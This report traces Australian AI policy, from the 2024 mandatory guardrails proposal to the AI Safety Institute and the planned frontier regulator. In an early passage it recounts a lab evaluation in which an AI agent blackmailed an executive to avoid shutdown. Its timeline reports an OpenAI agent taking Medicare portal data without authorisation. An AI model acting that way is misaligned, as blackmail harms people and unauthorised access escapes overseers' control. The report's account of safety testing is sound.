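# Australia's AI Safety Institute: from proposed guardrails to an advisory body and a planned regulator

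## What the institute is and how Australia came to have one

The Australian AI Safety Institute is a branch of the federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the industry department). Its staff test advanced AI models, track the harm AI does in use, and advise other parts of government on both. The government announced it on 25 November 2025, and it started work in 2026. It cannot compel companies to do anything, and much of the Australian argument over AI since then has been about whether that matters.

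Several other countries already had such a body, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, according to Information Age's *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*. These institutes all exist for much the same reason. AI companies know far more about their models than governments do, and an institute gives a government its own technical staff who can check.

Their main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In his 2026 speech *AI Safety Forum*, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, described one that a major AI laboratory had published the year before. The researchers let an AI agent (a model that takes actions towards a goal with little supervision) manage the email of an invented company. In the inbox, the agent found an executive's plan to shut it down at five that afternoon and evidence that the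 executive was having an affair. It chose to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of trials. Charlton added that the researchers had engineered the situation and that nobody had seen such behaviour in the real world.

Someone other than the evaluator, usually a regulator, may have to act on an evaluation's findings. A regulator administers an Act of Parliament and holds statutory powers, which are powers the Act gives it, such as demanding documents or imposing penalties. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) is an independent regulator with functions under the Privacy Act 1988. The eSafety Commissioner is another, and has enforced Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 since December 2025, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

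The institute has nothing comparable. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources told ministers that the institute "is not a compliance or enforcement body" and "has no statutory powers" in *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of briefings that it later released under freedom of information law. Ayres and Charlton (2025) had promised more in the announcement, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, which said the institute would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". A week after the announcement, the government published a narrower, accurate description in its National AI Plan. In the plan's chapter *Keep Australians safe*, the department wrote that the institute would support existing regulators with independent advice, and that those regulators would remain responsible for AI harms in their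 own fields.

Australia's AI Safety Institute lists three goals on its website: to analyse and test new models and applications, to support regulators and agencies as they respond to risks and harms, and to shape the development and governance of AI in Australia's interests. It does not run an advice service for the public. The National AI Centre, another part of the industry department, turns the institute's findings into practical guidance for businesses.

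### How Canberra makes such decisions

A minister is a member of Parliament who heads an area of government. A department is the permanent staff of public servants who advise the minister and carry out the minister's decisions. Much of what a government does requires only a minister, a department and some money.

Released briefings show that on 24 November 2025, the day before the announcement, a senior official in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources signed off a submission to the minister on how the department planned to set up the institute. The department asked the minister to "note" the approach by 8 December, on a form with two possible replies, "Noted" and "Please discuss". The government had already made its decision by the time the submission was signed off, and officials had drafted a media release and talking points at the request of the minister's office.

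The institute's funding came from the Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook, the budget update that the government publishes each December, which gave the department a little under $30 million over four years. The minister confirmed the source of the funding at the press conference on announcement day, according to *Australia to establish AI safety institute* (Sinha, 2025). No Act established the institute, so a later government could merge it into another body without repealing one.

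However, a government needs an Act of Parliament to impose new legal duties on companies, such as requiring AI developers to report incidents and fining those that don't. The bill has to pass both the House of Representatives and the Senate. Before drafting a bill, a department commonly publishes a consultation paper, which sets out a problem and some options and invites written replies. The paper doesn't commit the government to anything, so it can propose a detailed scheme, collect hundreds of submissions and then drop it. This is roughly what happened to the mandatory guardrails, the binding duties for high-risk AI that the industry department proposed in 2024.

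Ed Husic, Minister for Industry and Science until May 2025, ran both rounds of consultation on AI rules. His successor, Tim Ayres, the Minister for Industry and Innovation and Minister for Science, announced the institute. Charlton, the Assistant Minister for Science, Technology and the Digital Economy, works alongside Ayres and has done much of the public explaining. Anthony Albanese has been Prime Minister throughout, and in 2026 he moved a growing share of AI policy into his own department.

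AI falls within almost every minister's area, and until July 2026 each had dealt with it separately. *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a release that month by Rowland, Wells and colleagues on the government's plans for everyday AI harms, carried the names of six ministers. In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney the same month, Albanese announced an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet to coordinate the work. He also listed ministers' responsibilities, including copyright for the Attorney-General, productivity for the Treasurer and AI in schools for the Education Minister. The institute stayed in the industry department.

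### The vocabulary of the debate

Many of the terms go back to a consultation paper by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), referred to here as the proposals paper. The department uses "guardrail" to mean a preventative measure that requires people who develop or deploy AI to take particular steps before anything has gone wrong, such as assessing a system before it goes on the market.

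The proposed guardrails applied only to high-risk AI. *Australian Government proposes package of AI reforms*, by the law firm Clayton Utz, describes two categories of high-risk system. The first covered systems whose uses developers and deployers could know or foresee, if those uses could seriously harm someone's rights, health or legal position, or harm groups or society at large. The department had in mind systems such as software that ranks job applicants. The second covered highly capable general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance.

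General-purpose AI is a model that people can use for many purposes, including ones its developer did not plan. The same language model may draft a lease and debug software. The proposals paper gave OpenAI's GPT and DALL-E models as examples. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* quotes that passage under the heading of defining high-risk AI, one of the points on which the bank had concerns or wanted clarity.

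Frontier AI is a narrower term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which models count changes over time. OpenAI's current flagship is frontier AI, but the one it sold three years ago no longer is, though it is still a general-purpose model and people can still use it to do harm.

A technology-neutral law governs conduct regardless of the tool a person uses. For example, the rule against misleading consumers covers a shop's chatbot as well as its sales staff. Australia's AI Safety Institute lists privacy, consumer protection, online safety, workers' rights and anti-discrimination as areas where Australian law is "largely" technology-neutral. The qualifier is fair because lawmakers wrote most of these rules with human decision-makers in mind.

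### From the discussion paper to the planned regulator

Husic opened the first consultation in 2023, asking in *Safe and responsible AI* whether Australia's existing safeguards were fit for purpose. The government at first leaned towards new rules. In its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, it undertook to set up an expert body to help develop options for guardrails, and a temporary AI Expert Group began work in early 2024. The budget set aside money for a permanent advisory body to follow it, with members from civil society, industry and universities, but that body never met. Startup Daily reported that the industry department had told a senator the appointments would not proceed and that it would rely on existing mechanisms, targeted consultation and the new institute. The institute, staffed by public servants, therefore took over part of the job of a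 body that would have included outsiders.

The July and August 2026 dates in the list come from Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), and the 2024 consultation dates come from *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024).

- 1 June 2023: Husic releases a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI; comments close on 4 August.
- January 2024: the government publishes its interim response and turns its attention to high-risk AI.
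- 5 September 2024: Husic proposes ten mandatory guardrails; comments close on 4 October.
- May 2025: Husic leaves the ministry and Ayres takes over the industry portfolio.
- 25 November 2025: Ayres and Charlton announce the institute.
- 2 December 2025: the government releases the National AI Plan and sets the guardrails aside; the budget update later that month funds the institute.
- April 2026: the industry department's target date for a working institute.
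- 18 June 2026: an OpenAI agent takes information without authorisation from a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.
- 15 July 2026: Albanese creates the Office of AI and promises mandatory Australian Standards for AI.
- 20 August 2026: a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence comes into being in Parliament.
- September 2026: the government learns of the June breach from OpenAI and commissions a rapid review.
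- 10 November 2026: Albanese announces binding rules for frontier developers and a regulator to enforce them.

### Three positions

These policy changes reflect three views of what Australia should do. The first is that it needs binding guardrails wherever AI could do serious harm. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources took this view in its proposals paper, which described the current regulatory system as "not fit for purpose to respond to the distinct risks that AI poses". In *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer*, Husic (2024) offered three ways to legislate the guardrails: write them into existing laws one by one, pass a framework law that adapts the existing laws together, or pass an Australian AI Act. All three would have put duties on the companies that build high-risk systems and on the organisations that use them.

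Others hold that existing laws are mostly enough, provided the regulators who enforce them have expert help. The National AI Plan takes this position, and the institute provides that help. Charlton defended the approach in the 2026 speech by arguing that AI will appear in every sector and that the regulators of medicines, workplaces and consumer markets already know their own sectors: "That is not fewer rules. That is faster rules". He acknowledged that some of those regulators would need new powers. *From proposed mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan* (Kosterit, 2026) records that the Productivity Commission approved of the change and that several experts complained the plan had no clear means of enforcement.

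The latest plan would regulate developers of frontier models and leave other companies under the general law. The rules Albanese announced in November 2026 would require these developers to give independent evaluators access, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and notify the government rapidly of incidents, with significant penalties for failure, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The regulator does not yet exist in law, and the government aims to bring legislation for its AI standards to Parliament in early 2027. The institute would remain, and officials said it would carry out the independent safety assessments of models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

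The second and third positions are compatible, and the government now holds both. To see how all three differ, suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic tool that runs on an American company's frontier model, and the tool misses tumours in one group of patients. The guardrails would have required the tool's maker and the hospital to test it and manage its risks before any patient was harmed. On the existing-laws view, the medicines regulator and discrimination law already cover the case, and the institute's job is to warn the regulator about the model's weaknesses. Rules for frontier developers would add duties only for the American company, and Albanese's announcements so far concern security, serious risks and misbehaving models, which may not include a missed tumour.

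Whether existing law is enough is therefore partly a factual question that has to be answered regulator by regulator. The June breach complicates it, because ABC News reported that it was unclear whether the intrusion had broken any Australian law. Whether advice without powers works depends largely on the companies. The institute works with frontier laboratories under memorandums of understanding, which may be enough while the laboratories are willing to cooperate. Critics doubt that this arrangement can protect the public. The Greens senator David Shoebridge objected to the Office of AI because it would have no statutory powers, and told SBS that it was "not going to deliver the protections Australians have been asking for".

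Regulating uses and regulating developers can overlap. The 2024 proposal was mainly about uses, but it also covered the most capable general-purpose models regardless of use, so it already contained a version of the rule Albanese announced two years later. Rules about uses apply to organisations such as hospitals and employers, which are in Australia and already known to regulators. Rules about frontier developers involve watching only a handful of companies, but OpenAI, whose agent got into the Medicare portal, is American.

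## The case for binding guardrails on high-risk AI

Supporters of binding guardrails believe some harm from AI is too serious, or too hard to undo, to deal with only through complaints afterwards. They want the law to require people who build and use risky systems to take precautions before harm occurs. The industry department adopted this view in the fifteen months between its first discussion paper and its proposals paper.

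### Two rounds of consultation

The exploratory discussion paper of June 2023 contained 20 questions, with answers due by 26 July, according to *Mind the Gap* (2023), a note on the consultation by the law firm Cornwalls. The department later extended the deadline by nine days. *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia*, by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, describes a draft model with three levels of risk. A spam filter was low-risk, and its owner would do only a basic self-assessment. Software that made a first judgement of a business loan applicant's creditworthiness was medium-risk, which meant a fuller self-assessment and plain-language notices. High-risk systems, such as surgical robots and self-driving cars, were those with "systemic, irreversible or perpetual" effects, and they would need an impact assessment reviewed by outside experts. A year later,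 the department set a much lower bar for high risk.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received more than 500 submissions, over 20 per cent of them from individuals. It also heard from 345 people at virtual town halls and more than 200 at roundtables.

In its interim response of January 2024, the Australian Government reported that almost all submitters wanted it to act, and that they broadly agreed voluntary commitments from companies were not enough. That demand supports Husic's statement, reported in iTnews' *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI*, that the government had heard "loud and clear" that Australians wanted stronger guardrails for higher-risk AI. But submitters did not agree on how to change the law. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, through amendments or guidance from regulators, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to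 want new laws or a dedicated AI Act. Submitters named at least ten bodies of law that might need updating or clarifying, including consumer, privacy, health and copyright law.

In its interim response, the government concluded that existing laws "likely do not adequately prevent" harm from AI before it occurs. It promised to consult on mandatory guardrails and said its immediate focus would be on whether they were appropriate. The Human Technology Institute, a research body at the University of Technology Sydney, became one of the main advocates of the guardrails. In *HTI welcomes the Govt's interim response to AI consultation*, it interpreted the response more strongly, as recognition that existing law could not protect Australians from AI harms.

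A temporary AI Expert Group then advised the department. Husic (2024), in *New artificial intelligence expert group*, named its twelve members, who first met on 2 February 2024 and had until 30 June to finish. They included Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of the national research agency CSIRO, the AI researcher Toby Walsh, and Ed Santow, a co-founder of the Human Technology Institute. Most were academics or lawyers, and Husic listed none as working for a large AI developer. The Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024) quotes the terms of reference, under which the group would advise on "immediate work to develop options for mandatory guardrails". A few weeks earlier, the government had still been considering whether to have any.

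The Department of Industry, Science and Resources developed the ten guardrails in consultation with this group and published them in September. This time people had four weeks to reply, less than half as long as in 2023. *Mandatory Guardrails*, a summary of one submission, says the short window left no time to coordinate a wider set of views. The department still received more than 300 submissions, according to its *Published responses*.

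### Why act before anyone is harmed

Under most Australian law that touches AI, people who suffer a loss may get a remedy if they complain or sue afterwards. The Australian Government's interim response raised the concern that the speed and scale of AI can make harm difficult or impossible to reverse. A flawed screening tool can unfairly reject thousands of job applicants across many employers before anyone compares the results, far more than the few dozen a prejudiced recruiter may reject in a year. An applicant who wins a complaint two years later will rarely get the job.

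The Department of Industry, Science and Resources described gaps in existing law in its proposals paper. Much of that law assumes that a person makes the decisions, so it can be unclear whether a system's developer or its deployer (the organisation that uses it to provide a product or service) is responsible for a bad decision. People may be unable to enforce their legal rights because neither they nor the regulator can see how a system reached its result. Few rules cover how models are trained. Most existing duties fall on the businesses that use AI, which often can't inspect or alter the systems they have bought. Each regulator has powers only in its own field, so a precaution required in one sector may not be required in another.

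The department also cited harms that had already happened. Amazon abandoned a hiring program that favoured men. Police arrested an African American man after facial recognition software wrongly identified him. A pulse oximeter overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, who then received too little treatment. These examples illustrate the argument well because testing before release might have caught all three problems. However, most of the department's cases came from overseas, and it did not estimate how common such failures are in Australia.

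It also cited deepfake pornography, with almost 150,000 new videos appearing on the 40 most used sites in the first three quarters of 2023. The guardrails would probably have done less about this because they put no duties on end users, and a person who sets out to abuse a model is unlikely to label the results.

Australian law already regulated some products and technologies before harm occurred. As the Department of Industry, Science and Resources pointed out, medicines and medical devices must meet safety requirements before they go on sale, and gene and nuclear technologies have their own rules. The eSafety Commissioner had begun to apply the same approach to AI. Since March 2024, an enforceable code has required search engines to take steps to stop their AI features from returning child sexual abuse material. That code covers only the most serious illegal content, and supporters of the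 guardrails wanted comparable duties wherever AI could do serious damage.

Supporters of binding guardrails also cited public opinion. In an Ipsos survey of 31 countries, Australians were the most nervous about AI, with 69 per cent worried about its use, compared with 23 per cent of Japanese. Only 20 per cent of Australians thought it would improve the job market. The department cited a 2024 University of Queensland survey by Saeri, Noetel and Graham to support its statement that the community expects governments to safeguard AI systems. A cross-country survey is better evidence of general feeling than the consultation was, because people who write submissions or attend town halls choose to take part. But a worried respondent might want an AI Act, a stronger Privacy Act or simply less AI at work, so the figures are stronger evidence of support for some kind of action than for the ten proposed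 guardrails.

When releasing the proposals paper, Husic argued that protection would also help the industry, because more people would use AI if they trusted it. By this reasoning, businesses would benefit from knowing the rules, and customers would accept AI more readily if someone had checked it. The department believed low trust was already slowing adoption, but it did not estimate how much binding rules would speed it up.

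Some organisations doubted that companies could be left to manage the risks themselves. Shortly before the first consultation, the Human Technology Institute had surveyed, interviewed and run workshops with more than 300 company directors and executives, and it concluded that their risk management was inadequate for AI, King & Wood Mallesons reported. Reset Tech Australia's *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* opposed both voluntary schemes and co-regulation, in which an industry helps to write its own rules.

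### The test for high-risk AI

Under the 2024 scheme, an organisation would have judged a system by what people would use it for. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed six principles, lettered (a) to (f), and wanted organisations to weigh them together. They would consider the risk of harm to:

- (a) a person's rights under Australian human rights law or Australia's international obligations
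- (b) a person's physical or mental health or safety
- (c) a person's legal position or reputation, or something of similar significance, such as access to housing or finance
- (d) groups of people, or the collective rights of cultural groups
- (e) the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law

Principle (f) was the severity and extent of those harms. It was meant to keep the scheme from covering everything, because almost any software could slightly affect somebody's rights. An organisation would consider who was likely to be harmed, how many people, how severe and how probable the harm was, and whether its safeguards worked. The department set no score or threshold for this assessment.

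In its examples, software that decides whether a candidate is suitable for a job would be high-risk. A rostering system could be, for instance if it ignored an employee's caring duties. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records and face recognition that unlocks a phone would probably not be.

The European Union had instead written a list of high-risk uses into its AI Act, and Canada had proposed one in its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill then before its Parliament. A business can tell more quickly from a list whether the law applies to it, but a list can include harmless uses and omit new high-risk ones. The department favoured principles for their flexibility but asked submitters whether they preferred a list. It also proposed to treat defence and national security uses separately, as the EU and the United States did.

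The department treated general-purpose models as a second category of high-risk AI, but its proposals paper was inconsistent about which ones to include. In one place, the department described the category as covering only "advanced, highly-capable" general-purpose models. Eleven pages later, it proposed applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models, which could have included small models with little capacity for harm.

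It asked submitters which approach was right, and whether to set a threshold based on technical capability, such as 10^25 or 10^26 computing operations. (The glossary defined the unit as operations per second, but such thresholds normally count the total operations used in training.) Canada's bill covered every general-purpose model, while the EU applied some duties to all of them and more to those that posed "systemic risk".

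### The ten guardrails

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wanted each duty to fall on whoever had the information and control to carry it out. It defined a developer as anyone who designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications. One organisation could be both developer and deployer.

| Guardrail | What the developer would do | What the deployer would do |
|---|---|---|
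| 1. Accountability | Publish who is responsible, how it will comply and how it trains staff | Publish who oversees the system in use |
| 2. Risk management | Identify and reduce risks in the system | Follow the instructions and manage the risks of its own use |
| 3. Data and security | Check the quality and origin of training and test data, and store it securely | Check and protect any data it adds |
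| 4. Testing and monitoring | Test the model before release and refine the system afterwards | Watch the system for new risks |
| 5. Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand it and step in | Give the people who oversee it the skills to do so |
| 6. Informing people | Build in labels for AI-generated content where feasible | Tell people when AI makes decisions about them or interacts with them, and label content |
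| 7. Challenge | No separate duty | Set up a way for affected people to complain |
| 8. Supply chain | Explain the system's abilities, limits and risks to deployers | Report incidents and new risks to the developer |
| 9. Records | Document design, data, training and testing | Keep records of deployment and use |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Show compliance before the system goes into use | Possibly repeat the assessment after retraining or major changes |

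Some of these duties were less strict than their headings suggest. Where requiring a person to approve every decision would be impractical or might make a system less reliable, human oversight could instead mean that someone was able to review and reverse the system's decisions. Organisations would make their "best efforts" to label AI-generated content, because watermarks and similar techniques still had technical flaws.

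Developers of general-purpose models would also have had to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Any organisation training a large state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities would have had to disclose the training run to the government. This disclosure requirement broadly resembles the duties for frontier developers that Albanese announced in 2026.

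Responsibilities were hardest to divide between developers and deployers for open models. A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers keeps control of it, but if it releases the model for anyone to download, a deployer can alter it and the developer may never know. The department left open what obligations each should have in that case, and how to stop companies from calling a model open source just to avoid the rules.

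### A recruitment tool under the scheme

Suppose an Australian software company uses an American company's general-purpose model to build a tool that ranks job applications and automatically rejects the lowest-ranked. It sells the tool to a supermarket chain that receives 50,000 applications a year.

The tool could discriminate by sex, race, age or disability, so principle (a) applies. Losing a chance at a job is a significant effect on a person under (c), and if the errors fall mainly on one group, (d) applies too. Physical safety matters little. Under (f), the number of applicants and the lack of a human decision-maker raise the risk. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had already said that a service of this kind would be high-risk, though the supermarket might argue that its safeguards reduce the risk.

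Both companies would then publish who was accountable for the tool (guardrail 1) and assess what could go wrong (2). The software company would check whether its training data came mostly from one group, such as male applicants (3). It would test whether equally qualified people from different groups received similar rankings, and the supermarket would keep monitoring the results after launch (4). A recruiter would need the ability and the training to overrule a ranking (5).

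Applicants would learn that AI had helped to decide their applications (6), and rejected applicants could complain to the supermarket and have someone review the decision (7). The software company would tell the supermarket about known weaknesses, such as poor results for people with gaps in their employment, and the supermarket would report failures back (8). Both would keep records (9). The software company would need to show that the tool complied before the supermarket used it (10). The American company would be responsible for the underlying model, including explaining its limits to the software company.

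By contrast, a rejected applicant who has only discrimination law to rely on may not know that software made the decision. If she suspects it did, she has to show that it treated her unfairly without seeing how it worked. The guardrails would have given her the information she needed to use her existing right to equal treatment, and they might have led the software company to fix the tool before she applied.

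If the supermarket retrained the tool on its own hiring records, it might count as a developer and would probably need a new conformity assessment. The department had not decided how far a deployer could adapt a system before it counted as a developer, which many businesses would have needed to know.

### The voluntary standard

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) on the same day as the proposals paper. Organisations could use it immediately, while the government decided on legislation. It applied to all organisations that developed or used AI, whatever the risk, but its detailed advice was for deployers. The department explains in its *Introduction to the standard* that deployers made up most of the Australian businesses involved with AI and had the greatest need for guidance. Advice for developers was to follow in a later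 version.

The voluntary standard's first nine guardrails closely matched the proposed mandatory ones. The tenth replaced the conformity assessment with engaging the people an organisation's systems affect and considering their needs, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness. A conformity assessment certifies that an organisation has met its legal obligations, and a voluntary standard creates none. The supermarket might consult disability groups about how the recruitment tool treats applicants, but nobody would have to certify the tool before use.

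The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails* states that the standard created no new legal duties. It could still have some force through contracts, because it included advice on what deployers should ask of their suppliers. A large supermarket could refuse to buy a tool without test results, though a small shop would have little bargaining power against a global AI company. When Husic announced the standard, he said "From today, we're starting to put those protections in place", which overstated the effect of a document that organisations were free to ignore. In October 2025 the department published simpler guidance, with six practices instead of ten.

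### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources did not choose between the three legal routes Husic had announced. Amending existing laws one at a time would have caused the least disruption, because businesses and regulators already know those laws. A company in a single sector would also avoid duplicate rules, and the government could learn as it went. The British government under Rishi Sunak had taken a similar approach, although its successor announced in July 2024 that it would seek legislation for the most powerful models.

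But sector-by-sector reform would be slow, and regulators with other priorities or few technical staff might leave AI until last. It could also worsen the inconsistencies the guardrails were meant to fix. The most serious problem for supporters of prevention was that duties applying before a product goes on sale would be possible only where existing law already allowed them, as it does for medical devices. No Australian regulator approves hiring software before employers buy it, so the most important duties might not have applied to the recruitment tool.

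A framework law would have put one set of definitions and guardrails in a single Act. Those provisions would have no force until Parliament amended other Acts to refer to them, and existing regulators would then enforce them with the penalties they already have. Australia already has a law like this, the Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014, which supplies standard investigation and enforcement powers for other Acts to adopt. The advantage is that "high-risk" would mean the same thing to every regulator. But the gaps between regulators would remain, and developers might still be outside their powers. Several departments would also have to agree to change their laws at about the same time.

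An Australian AI Act would have created duties that applied directly, with an independent regulator to enforce them wherever no existing regulator could. The department expected only this option to cover developers and deployers across the whole economy. A single regulator could also build expertise and share it with other regulators. However, a new regulator would cost money and take time to set up, and companies could face two sets of obligations for the same system.

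To avoid such overlap, the department would have followed Canada's bill and excluded fields where the law already gave similar protection, such as medical devices. But the Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025 without becoming law. The AI Act still had the best coverage of the three on the department's analysis, and anyone who accepted the department's account of the gaps in existing law had good reason to prefer it.

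### Objections and replies

Industry's response to the scheme was mixed. The Tech Council of Australia supported the release of both the proposals paper and the voluntary standard, and welcomed the government's risk-based approach. Many of the objections were about how the guardrails would work in practice.

One objection to the guardrails was their cost. The Australian Information Industry Association, or AIIA (2024), worried that some businesses lacked the resources to comply fully with complex regulations, and asked for education, guidance and support. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources accepted that record keeping in particular could be a major burden on small and medium-sized firms, and suggested that they might keep less detailed records, as in the EU. It also expected organisations to fit the guardrails into existing processes and to benefit from rules that matched those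 of other countries. These replies are reasonable, but the department did not estimate the cost of compliance, so submitters could not judge whether the benefits would justify it.

Others thought the scheme might catch too much. AIIA worried that it could discourage useful tools such as software that defends against cyberattacks, and said the EU's AI Act and a Colorado law had recognised this problem. The department's test would have excluded much of this software because it makes no important decisions about people, although a tool that protects a power grid could be harder to classify. The department also asked for examples of low-risk uses that the principles might catch by accident, and was willing to add exemptions.

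*Mandatory Guardrails* went further and argued that one set of duties for all AI systems, developers and deployers would lead to "overregulation, underregulation, or both". A frontier model and a hiring tool pose very different dangers, and duties that suit one may be too heavy or too light for the other. The department planned to adjust the guardrails to each system's risk and each organisation's role, and it had proposed adversarial testing only for general-purpose models. But it was still asking submitters how to adapt the rest, so the objection remained largely unanswered.

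The guardrails could also overlap with existing duties. A bank that uses AI to assess loans, for example, already answers to financial regulators and must comply with privacy and discrimination law. The department said that, at least under an AI Act, a sector's own law could take precedence wherever it met or exceeded the new standard. The Human Technology Institute's *HTI submission DISR mandatory guardrails proposals paper* (2024) likewise recommended building on existing laws and enforcement mechanisms. Much would have depended on regulators agreeing where each regime applied, and the department expected to need a mapping exercise to work this out.

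Another weakness was that companies would often have assessed themselves. The Australian Government had recorded a warning from the first consultation that organisations would underestimate their risks if they did so. Yet under the 2024 scheme, an organisation would decide whether its own use of AI was high-risk, and a developer might also carry out its own conformity assessment. Independent assessors or government bodies could do this instead, but the department was unsure that enough people had the expertise.

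Strong enforcement could have made up for some of this, because a company is more careful with its own assessment when a regulator may check it. The department put off decisions on penalties and liability until the government had chosen a legal route. The Human Technology Institute wanted the legislation to cover enforcement, and discussed action by regulators and a new right to sue. The government set the scheme aside in December 2025 without publishing a bill that would have settled how the rules would be enforced.

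## The case for existing laws, and how the guardrails were set aside

People who would rely on existing laws accept that AI can cause serious harm, but argue that most of this harm is already unlawful, that rules written for one technology soon go out of date, and that broad new duties could discourage businesses from using helpful tools. The government moved towards this view during 2025 and adopted it in December.

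The Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the government on economic and social policy, made the most detailed case for existing laws. In December 2024 the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, asked it to hold five inquiries into raising productivity, including one on data and digital technology. The commission published an interim report from that inquiry in August 2025 and the final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), later that year. Its task was to find reforms that would raise productivity after Australia's slowest decade of productivity growth in 60 years, whereas the industry department had asked how to make AI safe and responsible.

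### Most harms are already unlawful

The Productivity Commission thinks few of AI's risks are wholly new. People faked images and manipulated public opinion long before AI, but AI lets them do it more cheaply and on a larger scale. The commission therefore wants lawmakers to ask how much AI increases the risk of a harm, and whether existing law can deal with the increase.

One of its examples is sexual deepfakes, which were once difficult and expensive to make. When AI made them cheap, Parliament passed the Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024, which made it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent. The offence covers real photographs as well as fake ones, so although Parliament had to change the law, it didn't have to write one specifically about AI.

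The commission prefers technology-neutral laws like this for several reasons. An employer who discriminates against job applicants breaks the same law with or without software. If Parliament banned only discrimination by AI, an employer could discriminate with another tool. Some employers might also avoid AI even where it was no worse than the method it replaced, and lawmakers would have to write another law when the next technology arrived.

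The commission accepted that neutral laws are sometimes not enough. Imported cars, for instance, must meet Australian design rules before anyone can drive them here, because the government judged that general law would not protect people from defective vehicles. This example also helps the case for the guardrails, whose supporters wanted much the same check for high-risk AI.

People can also agree that a law applies but disagree about whether it is adequate. The Fair Work Act 2009 requires enterprise agreements to include a clause on consulting employees about major workplace changes, which could include the introduction of AI. Unions told the commission that this requirement was insufficient for AI, while employer groups said it was sufficient.

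### What would have to come before an AI-specific law

The Productivity Commission wants agencies to carry out gap analyses, which are reviews of whether existing law deals with the ways people use AI in a particular field. The agency or regulator that already knows the field would do the work, in collaboration with the institute. Put in order, the commission's steps are:

1. Find out how people use AI in the field, or soon will, and whether this makes serious harm more likely than it would be without AI.
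2. Work out who can influence the risk.
3. Check whether existing law covers the extra risk, perhaps with better guidance or enforcement.
4. If it doesn't, amend that law or pass a new technology-neutral one.
5. Consider an AI-specific law only for uses where the earlier steps are not feasible or would not reduce the risk enough.

The right response depends on the kind of gap. If AI creates a new harm or makes a rare one common, Parliament may need to create an offence, as it did for deepfakes. If it is unclear whether an existing law covers AI, lawmakers can change its definitions. The Treasury found, for example, that the definition of "manufacturer" in consumer law might need to change to make clear what each business in an AI supply chain must do. If the law plainly applies but AI makes breaches more common, as it may with fraud, the government can give regulators more resources or raise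 the penalties.

The hardest gaps to close arise where AI makes it unclear who is legally responsible. The commission offered no general solution and thought the best answer would depend on the circumstances.

The supermarket's recruitment tool has a gap of this last kind, because a rejected applicant may be unable to show how the software ranked her. Under the commission's approach, officials would first look for a remedy in existing law, such as a right to ask any employer for the reasons behind a rejection, and would consider an AI-specific duty only if that failed. In the meantime, applicants would have no new protection.

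Some agencies had already started reviewing their laws. The 2024–25 budget provided just under $40 million over five years for work on safe and responsible AI, including clarifying and strengthening existing laws. The commission recommended one of the resulting reviews, by the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), as a template. The TGA, which regulates medicines and medical devices, found its legislation largely appropriate for AI, although some definitions might need to change. The health department also thought minor amendments might be enough. According to a summary by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the Treasury's review of consumer law found that Australians had the same strong protections for AI products as for traditional ones.

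These reviews are good evidence that existing law works reasonably well in the fields they covered. They are much weaker evidence about recruitment, because medical devices were already among the most closely regulated products in Australia, whereas no regulator checks recruitment software before an employer buys it. The commission urged agencies to begin the missing reviews immediately.

### Three objections to the guardrails

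The Productivity Commission liked the ten guardrails as voluntary advice, especially for small businesses with no formal risk procedures, but it had three objections to making them compulsory.

The Productivity Commission thought the department had ignored the part that existing laws, or new technology-neutral ones, could play. Its interim report pointed out that all ten guardrails had close parallels in the rules for medical devices, so a manufacturer might have to prove the same things twice. That would be a real burden, but the department had been willing to exempt such fields from an AI Act, and one of its three options was to amend existing laws. The commission's stronger argument was that nobody had yet established, field by field, where the gaps in existing laws were.

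The second objection was to treating every general-purpose model above a technical threshold as high-risk. The department had not set the threshold, and the commission feared that the rule might cover everyday chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, whatever people used them for.

The commission also objected that the guardrails would regulate processes, such as testing and risk planning, and so would not directly prevent harm. A company could complete every step and still sell a discriminatory tool. But the medical device rules, which the commission considered robust, contain similar requirements. If those requirements help keep unsafe devices off the market, similar ones might be useful in fields where no regulator imposes them.

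As a compromise, the Human Technology Institute suggested that the government carry out a quick, high-level gap analysis while it continued to work on the guardrails. The commission replied that the department had designed its 2024 proposal without such reviews and so could not show how the guardrails would fit with other laws. This is a fair criticism of the 2024 proposal but a less convincing reply to the compromise, because the department could have used the results of the gap analysis before it drafted a bill.

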